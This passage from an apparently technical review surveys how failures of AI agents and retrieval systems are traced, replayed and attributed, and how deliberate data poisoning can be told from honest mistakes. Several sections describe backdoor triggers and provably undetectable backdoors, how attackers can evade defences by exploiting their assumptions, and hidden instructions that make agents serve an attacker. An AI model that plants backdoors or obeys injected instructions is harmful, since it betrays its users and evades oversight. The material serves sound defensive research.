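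Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, solve this by considering the steps in every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the probability of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their recorded actions and the agents redraw the others. With $n$ steps, step $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $S$ contains the steps that come before $i$ in the order. In the example, $v$ is 0.09 with neither mistake in place, 0.30 with one, and 1 with both. The policy agent's mistake adds 0.21 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second, an average of 0.455. The checker's gets the same, and the two add up to 0.91.

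Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step model in which the first two steps have to fail together and the correct total is also 0.91. The estimates for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, which add up to 0.909 before rounding. A long run has too many possible orders to try them all, so the method tries only a sample, which makes its estimates less precise.

These artificial models show that the calculations work when the answer is known, but not how well the method explains real failures. The method also relies on simulated tools, since rerunning a real refund 20 times would pay the customer 20 times.

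### Whether the restored run is the same run

Any replay depends on the restored system being in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one, using a fixed procedure instead of a language model to choose the actions. The saved files were identical byte for byte, but the restored run diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time.

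The divergences occurred because the saved files didn't include the random-number generator's position. Computers draw random numbers from a fixed sequence, and without the position in that sequence, tools failed at different moments after the restoration. Saving the position removed every divergence. Five restored copies of a state always agreed with one another even when the position wasn't saved, so comparing copies would not have revealed the problem. The final grade didn't reveal it either, because the procedure retried failed calls until they worked.

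Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs and accepted a replay only if its printed outputs, database changes and test results all matched the original run. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the gap came from random expiry times in the text of login tokens. When they left printed outputs out of the comparison, 66 replays passed with the recorded settings and 70 passed with the resets.

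Matching outputs can also hide differences in stored data. In one case that had passed every check, Liu and Lu sent the same password-reset request to two restored copies. Both gave the same response but stored different data, because their random-number generators were at different positions. Such a difference may never affect an investigation's result, but an investigator who compares only the visible outputs can't tell whether it does.

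Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a reporting standard. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should restore the state before the failure, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. They might repair an error, insert one, attribute the same words to a different source, or substitute neutral text of the same length. The report should also include a replay certificate, which gives the measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original.

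An investigator can fairly compare corrected and uncorrected reruns if both start from the same restored copy. The certificate connects that copy to the run that failed. For models on a provider's servers, where exact repetition may be impossible, the proposed standard instead calls for evidence that restored and original runs produce similar distributions of outcomes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that rerun agents from an intermediate point, including Shah's, but found no such certificate reported for any of them.

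### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test how well language models diagnose failures. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. The model under test reads a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The system restores the state before that step, checking that every earlier result is reproduced exactly, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue on its own. The score, causal repair, compares $m'$, the number of successes in five such continuations, with $m$, the number in five more that keep the agent's original action:

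$$\text{causal repair}=\frac{m'-m}{5}$$

The continuations with the original action are a placebo. They measure how often the agent would have recovered anyway, which is important because replaying the original action at a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time.

The test used 62 failures that the agents tended to repeat. Among 13 models, Grok 4.7 scored highest, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at 32.3 points, but reached 47.4 with more reasoning. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired, some of which may have needed more than one correction.

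One late-delivery case shows how a reasonable-looking diagnosis can fail. The agent had sent the customer an incomplete email at step 43 of 44. Nine models replaced the email, and each replacement led to success in four or five of five reruns, compared with one for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. None of its five reruns succeeded, while three did with the original refund. Five reruns are too few to settle a single case, but the average over 62 cases is more reliable.

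Always choosing the last step works badly here, although it beats most methods on some labelled datasets. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to do this, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. Agreement with other models was also a poor guide to how well a model repaired failures. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, in 87% of cases, but ranked only eighth at repair.

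A repair can succeed at a later step than the one where the failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the payment can work. Canale and Soulis accept either repair because an operator mainly wants a correction that works. Explaining why the agent went wrong requires finding the earlier step.

### Planting faults to get known answers

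Another way to test a diagnosis is fault injection, in which researchers plant a fault and check whether a diagnostic method finds it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called AgentChaosBench, in which the researchers planted ten kinds of fault in five multi-agent systems: an assistant for database queries, a book writer, a social media manager, a web page generator and a recruitment assistant. They ran each system on five inputs, once with each fault and once with none, for a total of 275 runs.

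The injected faults are in the system around the language model, such as a slow tool or a message that goes to the wrong agent. The language model and the input stay the same, so that a fault isn't confused with a reasoning error. The diagnosing model receives a record of a single run, with the timing, status, inputs and outputs of each operation but no sign of the injection. The full records have a median length of about 108,000 tokens, so there is also a condensed version with one line per operation. The diagnosing model has to rank the possible faults and name the affected component.

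The table shows how often DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest of the five models tested, named the right fault in its first three guesses on the condensed version.

| Planted fault | What happens | Found, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returns an error | 24 |
| Timeout | A request to another agent exceeds its time limit | 23 |
| Slow tool | A tool responds about 15 seconds late | 11 |
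| Wrong agent | A task goes to an agent that shouldn't receive it | 10 |
| Slow agent | Another agent responds about 15 seconds late | 7 |
| Corrupted output | A tool returns altered content | 4 |
| Wrong tool | A call reaches a different tool | 3 |
| Loop | The agent repeats the same call | 2 |
| Guardrail bypass | A safety check approves a request it should block | 1 |
| Context overflow | An oversized response enters the model's input | 0 |

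Its first guess was right 24.8% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. It identified the right component in 31% of cases, and both the fault and the component in 22%. It also correctly identified 22 of the 25 fault-free runs as having no fault.

Corrupted output is the fault most like a false refund page, because the tool works normally and returns plausible content. Giving the models a fault-free run of the same task for comparison raised one model's detection of context overflow by 55 percentage points and helped with some other faults, but detection of corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible false output doesn't differ from a correct one in any way the models can consistently interpret as corruption. The shop would need to check the refund page against its actual policy.

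Natural failures may look quite different from planted ones. *DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that look for the causes of data-processing failures, compares planted faults with ten real incidents and finds that the two sets share no fault categories. Nearly all the real incidents came from incorrect logic that produced no error message, while many of the planted faults damaged the structure of the data or caused visible errors. Models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the comparison covered only three models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, so it gives limited reassurance that results on planted faults carry over to real ones.

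Wording can also reveal planted errors, even when the natural errors come from the same type of task. Xu and Gao tested this on 468 such failures. A classifier that used the words of each step found 64.2% of the planted errors, while one that used only features such as the step's position and format found 44.6%. On natural errors, the word classifier did slightly worse, at 58.1% against 63.1%.

### Whether the same mistake happens again

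Replaying a failed run shows what would have fixed that run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation also predicts what the agent will do on other tasks. For example, if an agent calculates a result but stops before saving the report, the proposed cause might be that it overlooks saving the output whenever a task requires a file. ProbeAgent creates related tasks that still require a file but change the subject, data or file format. It then runs the same agent on them, and a language model judges whether the agent repeats the mistake.

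An explanation counts as describing the agent's general behaviour if the mistake recurs in at least two-thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings. If it recurs in none, the failure counts as specific to the original task. Huang and colleagues tested 119 of the 239 explanations they had collected:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of the siblings | 20 |
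| Recurred in some, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in none | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

About half of the explanations with enough siblings therefore never recurred. Such an explanation might be wrong, or the failure might have depended on some detail of the original task or happened by chance. The test for general behaviour is also fairly easy to pass, because a single occurrence in any attempt at a sibling is enough. A mistake an agent makes in 30% of its attempts would appear at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time.

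Writing the siblings is difficult too. Over 1,451 rounds of creating tasks, automatic checks rejected 349 candidates and a reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could get credit without doing the work.

For the shop, sibling tasks could help show whether the fault lies in the agent or in its material. If the policy agent tends to confuse two numbers on the same page, it should also confuse the delivery times for standard and express orders. If one wrong refund page caused the kettle reply, the agent should answer questions about other pages correctly.

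## Whether the evidence can show intent

If the shop replaces the refund page, reruns the assistant and gets the right answer, it knows that the page caused the error but not why the page was wrong. Anyone who calls the page poison is making three separate claims: that the error would not have happened without the page (causation), that the page differs from the ordinary data around it (abnormality), and that somebody put it there to cause the error (intent).

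One of these claims can be true of a piece of data when the others are not. The outdated refund page caused the error, but it looks like every other policy page and nobody meant any harm. A page in Welsh in an English database is abnormal but may never affect an answer. Even a deliberate insertion doesn't establish intent in this sense. Bouaziz and colleagues, for example, designed their secret prompts to show that somebody had trained on a dataset, not to make a model fail.

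Most forensic tests support causation or abnormality, and all of them can give a positive result when there was no attacker.

| Test | What a positive result supports | How it can happen without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Remove training examples, documents or memories and see whether the error disappears | Causation | The data contained an honest mistake |
| Score training examples by their gradients or activations | Causation, as an estimate | Somebody wrote down a false fact in good faith |
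| Ask a language model whether a document pushes towards the wrong answer | Causation, as a prediction | The document is outdated |
| Look for unusual images or wording | Abnormality | The data is rare, badly scanned or in another language |
| Search a model for a small signal that changes its answers | Abnormality | The model learned a shortcut from ordinary data |
| Check who supplied the data, when and how | Intent, if the records are suspicious enough | A shared account or an automatic import left the same records |

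Tracing accuracy measures how well a method picks out an attacker's examples when there is an attacker. A highly accurate method can therefore identify the examples that caused a failure without showing how likely it is that someone planted them deliberately.

### Checks for errors without an attack

Both main traceback methods check for errors unrelated to planted data. Shan and colleagues run a single round of their elimination method. If the mistake weakens no matter which of the two groups they remove, they conclude that poisoning didn't cause it.

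The reasoning is that an ordinary error depends on fine details of how the model fits its data. Suppose the model narrowly mistakes a blurred photo of a dog for a truck. Removing any large part of the training set changes those details and weakens the mistake. If a planted backdoor caused the mistake, the model would keep making it after losing only innocent data.

Shan and colleagues tested this check on four kinds of evasion attack against models with clean training data. For each of five datasets, they used 100 inputs per attack and 100 ordinary misclassifications. The check correctly ruled out poisoning for all 2,000 evasion inputs and all 500 ordinary misclassifications.

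That is a good result, but 500 ordinary errors are too few to show that false alarms are negligible. If the errors were independent, a false alarm rate of up to about 0.6% would still be compatible with seeing none. If a company investigated 10,000 wrong answers and planted data had caused ten of them, a rate of 0.6% would produce about 60 false alarms, six times the number of real cases.

The check can also miss an attack. If the poison is spread over both groups, removing either group may weaken the mistake, and the check will then report an ordinary error. Shan and colleagues mention this risk for attackers who disguise their poison, though in their experiments the disguise made the attack fail before it hid the poison.

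RAGForensics, which uses a language model to judge retrieved documents, has a simpler check. It traces and removes the suspect texts, then reruns the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack caused it, as when a language model learned something false in training and repeats it whatever the documents contain.

They describe this check but do not report testing it on errors that occurred without an attack. The check can also miss a real attack. On HotpotQA, the system sometimes still gave the attacker's answer after they had removed the flagged texts, and the check would have classed those attacks as ordinary errors. A single repeat can also make an ordinary error look like an attack, because answers vary between runs and a wrong answer may disappear by chance after the investigator removes a harmless document.

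### What the checks make of an honest mistake

The two checks separate errors caused by removable data from other errors, so they treat the outdated refund page the same way as a planted one. The judging model flags the page because it doesn't consider whether a text is correct. Once the page is removed, the assistant correctly answers "30 days". Because the error doesn't persist, the second check gives no reason to rule out an attack, and the page stays on the list of texts that RAGForensics labels as poisoned.

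An accident can corrupt training data in the same way as a deliberate attack. Suppose a warehouse photographs returned goods marked with a square yellow sticker, and a clerk accidentally labels the whole batch "truck" in a spreadsheet. An image classifier trained on those photos would learn to label images containing a yellow square "truck", as it would after the BadNet attack. The mislabelled photos would have similar gradients, and removing them from the training data would eliminate the error.

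A training program receives images and labels, not the reasons for them. If a clerk makes by mistake the same file that an attacker would make on purpose, training on it gives the same range of possible models. A test that examines only the file and the model must then give the same range of results in both cases, so no improvement to the test would reveal intent.

Scattered mistakes are probably less of a problem. If clerks mislabel images at random, the affected images have nothing in common and are unlikely to form a group that explains one error. But Shan and colleagues don't report testing either situation. The ordinary errors they studied were mistakes on test images, not accidental wrong labels in the training set. The closest test is an experiment in which Li and colleagues used RepT to trace simulated factual mistakes and found most of them.

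### Why a planted trigger can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no test can, in general, tell an accident from an attack without assumptions about the data or the attack. When the two leave different files, as they often will, a better test might tell them apart.

Their argument begins with robust statistics, the study of how to learn from partly corrupted data. Its methods rely on knowing roughly what clean data looks like. If clean measurements follow a bell curve around 10, a cluster at 25 stands out. Nobody has a comparable description of all ordinary photographs. Without one, a planted pattern looks the same as a rare natural one, because each is a feature that a small share of the images have in common.

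Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto photos of cats in ImageNet, leaving the label "cat" in place. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. The hats therefore worked as a backdoor trigger, although every altered photo showed a fairly plausible cat in a hat and was correctly labelled. Ordinary photos from owners who dress up their cats could have had the same effect.

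An attacker may not need to change the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make ordinary ImageNet models answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. Earlier work found that adding antlers to images makes models trained on CIFAR-10 more likely to answer "deer". A detector that looks for features with this much influence has no basis for flagging the hats but not the tennis balls.

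Khaddaj and colleagues show that existing defences all rely on assumptions, often unstated. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, and others that the trigger is small. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model handle clean inputs, which is false when the attacker leaves the labels correct. An attacker who knows which assumption a defence relies on can use it to evade that defence.

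Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average score that models give to the recorded label of images with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ other images in the training set have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

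A feature is strong if one more training image containing it helps the model a lot on other images that contain it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature in this sense, while sky is a weak one. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted trigger is stronger than any other feature shared by the same number of images. They argue that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no basis for a defence to single out the planted one.

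To find the strongest feature, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much including each training image changes the models' score on every other image. They looked for the group of images that most raise the models' scores on one another. If the trigger is the strongest feature, as they assume, and the estimates are accurate enough, this group consists of exactly the images with the trigger. An exact search takes too long, so they ran an approximate search many times and ranked the images by how often each appeared in the results.

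Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks. At first, the models correctly classified between 11% and 76% of images with the trigger. After the researchers removed the highest-ranked training images and retrained the models, the range was 83% to 85%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

This method works well as a defence, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation. In three of the eight tests, 1.5% of the training set (750 images) was poisoned, and the researchers removed the top 10% (5,000 images), so at least 85% of the images they removed had not been poisoned. Every dataset also has a strongest feature, whether or not anyone planted it.

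The assumption failed in one case, where 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the dataset still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, enough to give the backdoor its full effect. Adding another made no difference, so the measured strength of the trigger was close to zero. Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9%, where 50% is guessing. Training on random 30% subsets raised the score to 99.3%.

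Khaddaj and colleagues support their general claim with examples rather than a theorem. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. They consider a detector that has the whole training set, knows exactly how clean data is distributed, and must decide whether somebody replaced part of the set. It has to work against every attacker whose examples follow a sufficiently different distribution. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of possible examples, $\alpha$ the acceptable error rate, and $\beta$ the permitted overlap between the clean and poisoned distributions. When $|\mathcal X|$ is large, the training set must contain at least about

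$$N\approx\sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal X|\,\ln\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so $|\mathcal X|$ is $256^{3072}$, and for moderate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ the required number of images has about 3,700 digits. The real dataset has 50,000. An attacker can exploit this by drawing the poisoned examples from a secret random selection of ordinary ones. Unless the dataset is large enough for repeats to appear, it looks like an honest sample.

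The proof concerns detectors that must work against any attacker. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in particular situations, and an investigator who already has a wrong answer has information that their detector lacks. But a clean test result doesn't rule out an attack. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. For some training methods, this holds even if the investigator has the full model and training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to plant backdoors in a large class of deep networks so that the complete weights are statistically almost the same as those of an honestly trained model.

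### Triggers in models that nobody attacked

Triggers like tennis balls and antlers are common. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, examined 54 models from trusted sources and searched each for signals that worked like the triggers in 20 known attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model.

Some triggers that nobody planted were more effective than planted ones. In a standard image classifier from the official PyTorch website, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give one chosen answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test images. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the single word "tomatoes" could make it misjudge 90% of the test reviews. An investigator who found that word in a failed case might well suspect an attacker.

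Tao and colleagues found these signals by searching deliberately, with full access to the models. The signals are weaknesses that somebody could exploit, but the study doesn't show how often they cause errors in ordinary use. Its findings mean that an investigator can't conclude that someone planted a small signal just because it reliably controls a model's answer.

The main cause seems to be the training data. When Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random selections of 80% of the same dataset, triggers found in one model worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. In *Statistical Adversaries* (July 2026), Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski looked for patterns in ImageNet that go with certain labels more often than chance would explain, then showed that these patterns change models' predictions in predictable ways. The effect carried over to models with different designs. *Securing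 Code Understanding* (2026) describes similar weaknesses in language models for program code and traces them to benign training data.

Because natural triggers can carry over from one model to another, an investigator who suspects a supplier can try the trigger on a model trained without that supplier's data. If it works there too, the supplier's data wasn't necessary for the effect. If it doesn't work, that is weaker evidence of planting, because natural triggers don't always transfer. The natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in one common type of image classifier rarely worked on a vision transformer, which has a different structure.

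Natural triggers caused many false alarms in TrojAI, a competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams tried to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one round up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. A leading scanner raised over 400 false alarms on the 552 models when it allowed for large triggers. Many published results would not reveal this problem because, as Pichler and colleagues observe, almost all defence studies evaluate only backdoored models and report no false alarm rate for clean ones.

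Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY, a method for distinguishing natural triggers from planted ones. It identifies the internal features that separate two classes and the features that the trigger adds. If the two sets largely overlap, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural. If the trigger consists of something foreign to both classes, such as a purple polygon, EX-RAY classifies it as planted. In one test, a clean model had to distinguish two traffic signs, both blue octagons with different small symbols in the middle. A scanner found a trigger that changed the model's answer from the first sign to the second, and the trigger looked like the second sign's symbol. The two sets of features largely overlapped, so EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural.

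This removed 78% to 100% of the scanner's false alarms but led to up to 30% more missed backdoors. It also depends on the assumption that natural triggers resemble the class they make the model predict. If a model learned to associate hats with cats from unpoisoned photos, the hat would probably still fail the test, since hats don't distinguish cats from dogs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on the TrojAI programme, concludes that natural triggers make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. Its example is a model that always associates cows with grass.

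### Evidence about how the data got there

If the data and the model can't settle the matter, the investigator has to look at how the data arrived. Evidence bears on intent only to the extent that it is more likely after an attack than after an accident. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}{P(\text{accident}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{accident})}$$

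Tracing the kettle reply to the refund page barely changes the odds of deliberate poisoning, because a planted page and an outdated one are about equally likely to produce that result. Four other kinds of evidence can change the odds more, although each has innocent explanations.

Provenance is usually the most useful evidence. If the page's history shows that the policy team published it three years ago, when the limit really was 90 days, an accident is much more likely. If the page first appeared last week and nobody on the team recognises it, the shop has reason to worry, though a colleague may have drafted a proposal for a longer refund period and saved it in the wrong folder. Good provenance can also mislead, since a resentful employee could restore the genuine old page.

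Training data records may lead to a company that only passed the data on. Shan and colleagues note that data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers. They add that the records must be accurate and hard to tamper with, and that as of 2021, nobody had tested existing provenance systems on training data.

Access logs record which account made a change, when, and from where. A login from an unknown device just before the page appeared would be suspicious, as would a change by an account that never normally edits policies. But both can happen innocently when employees travel or cover for one another, and because employees share passwords, the log can't establish who was using the account. A normal-looking log doesn't rule out an attack either, because an insider has legitimate access, and an attacker who plants text on a website that the shop copies automatically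 never needs to log in.

Another sign of intent is a set of matching entries that arrive together. Attackers often need several, because a single poisoned training example has little effect and one planted document may be outweighed by genuine ones. But honest mistakes also come in batches. A labeller who misunderstands the instructions will mislabel every similar image, an import script may run twice, and several websites may copy the same mistaken article. Copies tend to share their wording, so five differently worded pages with the same false number, all from accounts opened on the same day, would be harder to explain as an accident.

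Content can be suspicious if somebody seems to have written it for one question. The malicious texts in PoisonedRAG, for example, copy the question they target, but an ordinary help page may also use a customer's question as its heading.

The repair that Zhang and colleagues recommend, adding a tagged text that the assistant will prioritize, resembles deliberate poisoning even more closely. A language model writes up to 30 words answering the exact question a user reported, and the system stores a copy of the question with the text so that the search will find it. Zhang and colleagues say they borrowed the idea of the tag from backdoor attacks. If the person who supplied the "correct" answer got it wrong, the database would contain a false text fitted to one question, with a trigger that makes the assistant treat it as true, even though nobody intended harm.

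Text that makes sense only as an attempt to manipulate a machine is stronger evidence of intent. An example is a sentence claiming that the page leads to the correct answer, which is useless to a customer. Zhang and colleagues tried this trick on RAGForensics. The most likely innocent explanation is a security test that somebody forgot to clean up, which the shop can check with its staff and contractors.

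Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence, but only if they don't share an innocent explanation. Suppose that, in the shop's experience, one wrong page in 50 is planted, odds of 1 to 49. The shop finds that an unfamiliar account added the refund page at three in the morning, and estimates that this is true of 40% of planted pages and 1% of honest mistakes. The odds of an attack become 40 to 49, a 45% chance. It then finds four more pages with the same false number, which it would expect in 60% of attacks and 3% of accidents. This raises the odds to 800 to 49, a 94% chance. But if the account belongs to an import script that runs every night and adds pages in batches, the script explains both the hour and the extra pages. The second calculation is then wrong, because the extra pages are no longer unusual for an accident. The shop should therefore find out what the account is for before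 it accuses anybody.

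## Poisoning forensics tried on ordinary failures

An investigator often doesn't know whether a wrong answer came from a bad document or a bad step, so a tool that could find either would be very useful. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, argue that poisoning forensics can't do both jobs. They also ran what seems to be the only direct comparison of poisoning forensics and failure localization on the same failed runs. They applied RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which Zhang and colleagues built to find planted documents, to ordinary failures from the Who&When dataset. Both did about as well as guessing. Xia and colleagues' own localization method, AgentLocate, named the right agent more than twice as often.

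### The argument

Xia and colleagues' reasoning has three parts:

1. An attack leaves traces, which lead back to a small number of harmful sources.
2. An ordinary failure builds up through many decisions and exchanges between agents, with no single corrupted input behind it.
3. A search for bad sources therefore can't find the step where an ordinary run went wrong.

Some attacks leave few visible signs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, generated 12,536 synthetic agent runs, including 5,536 in which a hidden instruction makes the agent act for an attacker, and trained a simple classifier on surface features of the runs. It caught 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent served the attacker from then on, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent soon went back to its task and 23.1% of those in which it waited before acting. An attack can also have more than one source. Chen,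 Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, examined 532 unsafe actions by agents. In 127 of them (24%), the attacker's influence also came through steps other than the main cause, such as earlier messages that built up a pretext.

The best reply is that even an ordinary-looking planted document leaves a causal trace if deleting it makes the wrong answer disappear. The outdated refund page leaves the same trace although nobody planted it, so this part of the argument is about bad sources in general, whether or not an attacker is behind them.

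Xia and colleagues write that ordinary failures have "no clear traceable origin", but this conflicts with the task of their method, AgentLocate, which is to locate the decisive error. Their example contains such an error. A user asks how much somebody could earn by collecting bottles, based on Wikipedia. One agent fails to find the price of a bottle, and another then assumes a price, which leads to the wrong answer.

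Benchmark labels do make failures look simpler than they are. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* that the annotators of Who&When often had to choose the most serious of several agents' mistakes, and *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) describes compounding errors as common in complex tasks. Even when one step is decisive, everything the agent read before it may have been correct. The argument depends only on this last point, which is much weaker than the claim that ordinary failures have no origin.

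Some forensic tools already work when there is no attacker. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a tool that finds which passages in a long input are responsible for a model's output. Its developers tested it mainly on malicious passages behind wrong answers, but they also used it to find the passages supporting a correct answer.

An investigator can find an influential passage and still not find the mistake. In the kettle run, the policy agent mistook the exchange limit on a page for the refund limit. A tool that looks for the text behind "90 days" may well return that page, but the page is correct. To find the mistake, the investigator has to compare what the agent read with what it should have concluded, which a search for influential text doesn't do.

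This is a good reason to expect forensic tools to miss failures in which the system misreads a page, but it doesn't apply to ordinary failures in which the page itself is wrong. The argument is based on the distinction between attacks and accidents, but the relevant distinction here is between bad sources and bad decisions.

### How AgentLocate works

AgentLocate starts with a judge, a language model that reads the failed run and names an agent and a step. The judge can read the log all at once or step by step, as the original Who&When methods do.

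Three evaluators then review the judge's proposal. In the main experiments they are the same language model as the judge, with three different prompts. One prompt asks for a neutral assessment, one for a terse answer, and one for evidence before a verdict. Each evaluator $h$ sees the run and the proposal, and gives its own choice of agent $i_h$ and step $t_h$, a reason, and a confidence $c_h$ between 0 and 1. The support for a candidate is the total confidence of the evaluators who chose it:

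$$A(i,t)=\sum_h c_h\,\mathbf 1\{(i_h,t_h)=(i,t)\}$$

Suppose the judge blames the writer at step 7 of the kettle run. Two evaluators instead choose the policy agent at step 4, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the third chooses the checker at step 6, with a confidence of 0.9. The policy agent wins with a combined confidence of 1.4 to 0.9, although the most confident evaluator chose the checker.

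Xia and colleagues fine-tune AgentLocate's judge on its own proposals, the evaluators' choices and reasons, and the winning candidates from a set of training runs. The fine-tuned judge then gives the final answer on new runs alone, without a vote. The training doesn't use the correct labels, so the judge learns from votes that may be wrong.

The paper compares the complete method with three simpler versions. These are the results on Who&When's algorithm-generated runs, which come from automatically assembled teams, when the judge reads the whole log:

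| Version | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without fine-tuning | 38.10% | 19.05% |
| Evaluators' vote | 52.38% | 28.57% |
| Judge fine-tuned on the correct labels | 54.76% | 23.81% |
| Complete AgentLocate | 69.05% | 38.10% |

Surprisingly, the judge does better after learning from votes that are right about half the time than after learning from the correct labels. Xia and colleagues think it learns more from the evaluators' explanations than from a bare label. That is possible, but another of their experiments suggests that chance plays a large part. The complete method named the right agent in 35.71% of cases with one evaluator, 69.05% with three, 52.38% with five and 66.67% with seven. The published setting, three, gave the best result, and there is no obvious reason why five should do so much worse than either three or seven.

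On a much larger test of 600 runs from Aegis-Bench, AgentLocate named the right agent 54.83% of the time with the same model and the whole log, compared with 46.17% for AgenTracer, the best of the other methods. Long runs remain difficult, and AgentLocate found the exact step in only 16.67% of Who&When's hand-crafted runs, which average about 50 steps.

### The direct comparison

Xia and colleagues compared AgentLocate with the two forensic tools only on the algorithm-generated runs. The table also includes their results for four other localization methods using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They call the original Who&When methods WhichAgent. ECHO condenses the log and combines several evaluators' opinions. AEGIS matches agents' behaviour to known types of error but doesn't name a step. The last row gives the random-guessing scores that Zhang, Yin and colleagues calculated for this part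 of Who&When.

| Method | Agent, whole log | Step, whole log | Agent, step by step | Step, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLocate | 69.05% | 38.10% | 69.05% | 33.33% |
| AgenTracer | 45.24% | 11.90% | 38.10% | 7.14% |
| AEGIS | 33.33% | – | 23.81% | – |
| WhichAgent | 30.95% | 19.05% | 7.14% | 2.38% |
| ECHO | 30.95% | 14.29% | 9.52% | 2.38% |
| RAGForensics | 30.95% | 9.52% | 33.33% | 19.05% |
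| RAGOrigin | 28.57% | 9.52% | 28.57% | 16.67% |
| Random guessing | 29.10% | 19.06% | 29.10% | 19.06% |

Given the whole log, the forensic tools were about as good as random guessing at naming the agent and somewhat worse than random guessing at naming the step. The agent scores are more informative because naming the agent is usually easier. In an experiment in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model that read the raw log named the right agent in 76% of the cases where its answer was wrong.

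The percentages imply only 42 test runs. AgentLocate named the right agent in 29 of them, RAGForensics in 13 and RAGOrigin in 12. If the results are treated as independent samples, a 95% interval for AgentLocate's lead over RAGForensics is about 18 to 58 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Xia and colleagues say they kept 40% of the data for testing, which would be about 50 of the 126 runs, but they don't explain why their results cover fewer. The difference probably doesn't affect which method did better. Even if RAGForensics had named the right agent in eight more runs and AgentLocate had failed in all of them, AgentLocate would still lead by 29 to 21.

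### Other explanations for the gap

Xia and colleagues attribute the gap to forensic tools looking for patterns that attackers leave and ordinary failures lack. But when the methods had the whole log, WhichAgent and ECHO, which were designed for ordinary failures, identified the right agent exactly as often as RAGForensics did. When the methods worked step by step, RAGForensics beat both by a wide margin. It also found the exact step more often than AgenTracer. A low score on this test is therefore poor evidence that a method was designed for a different problem.

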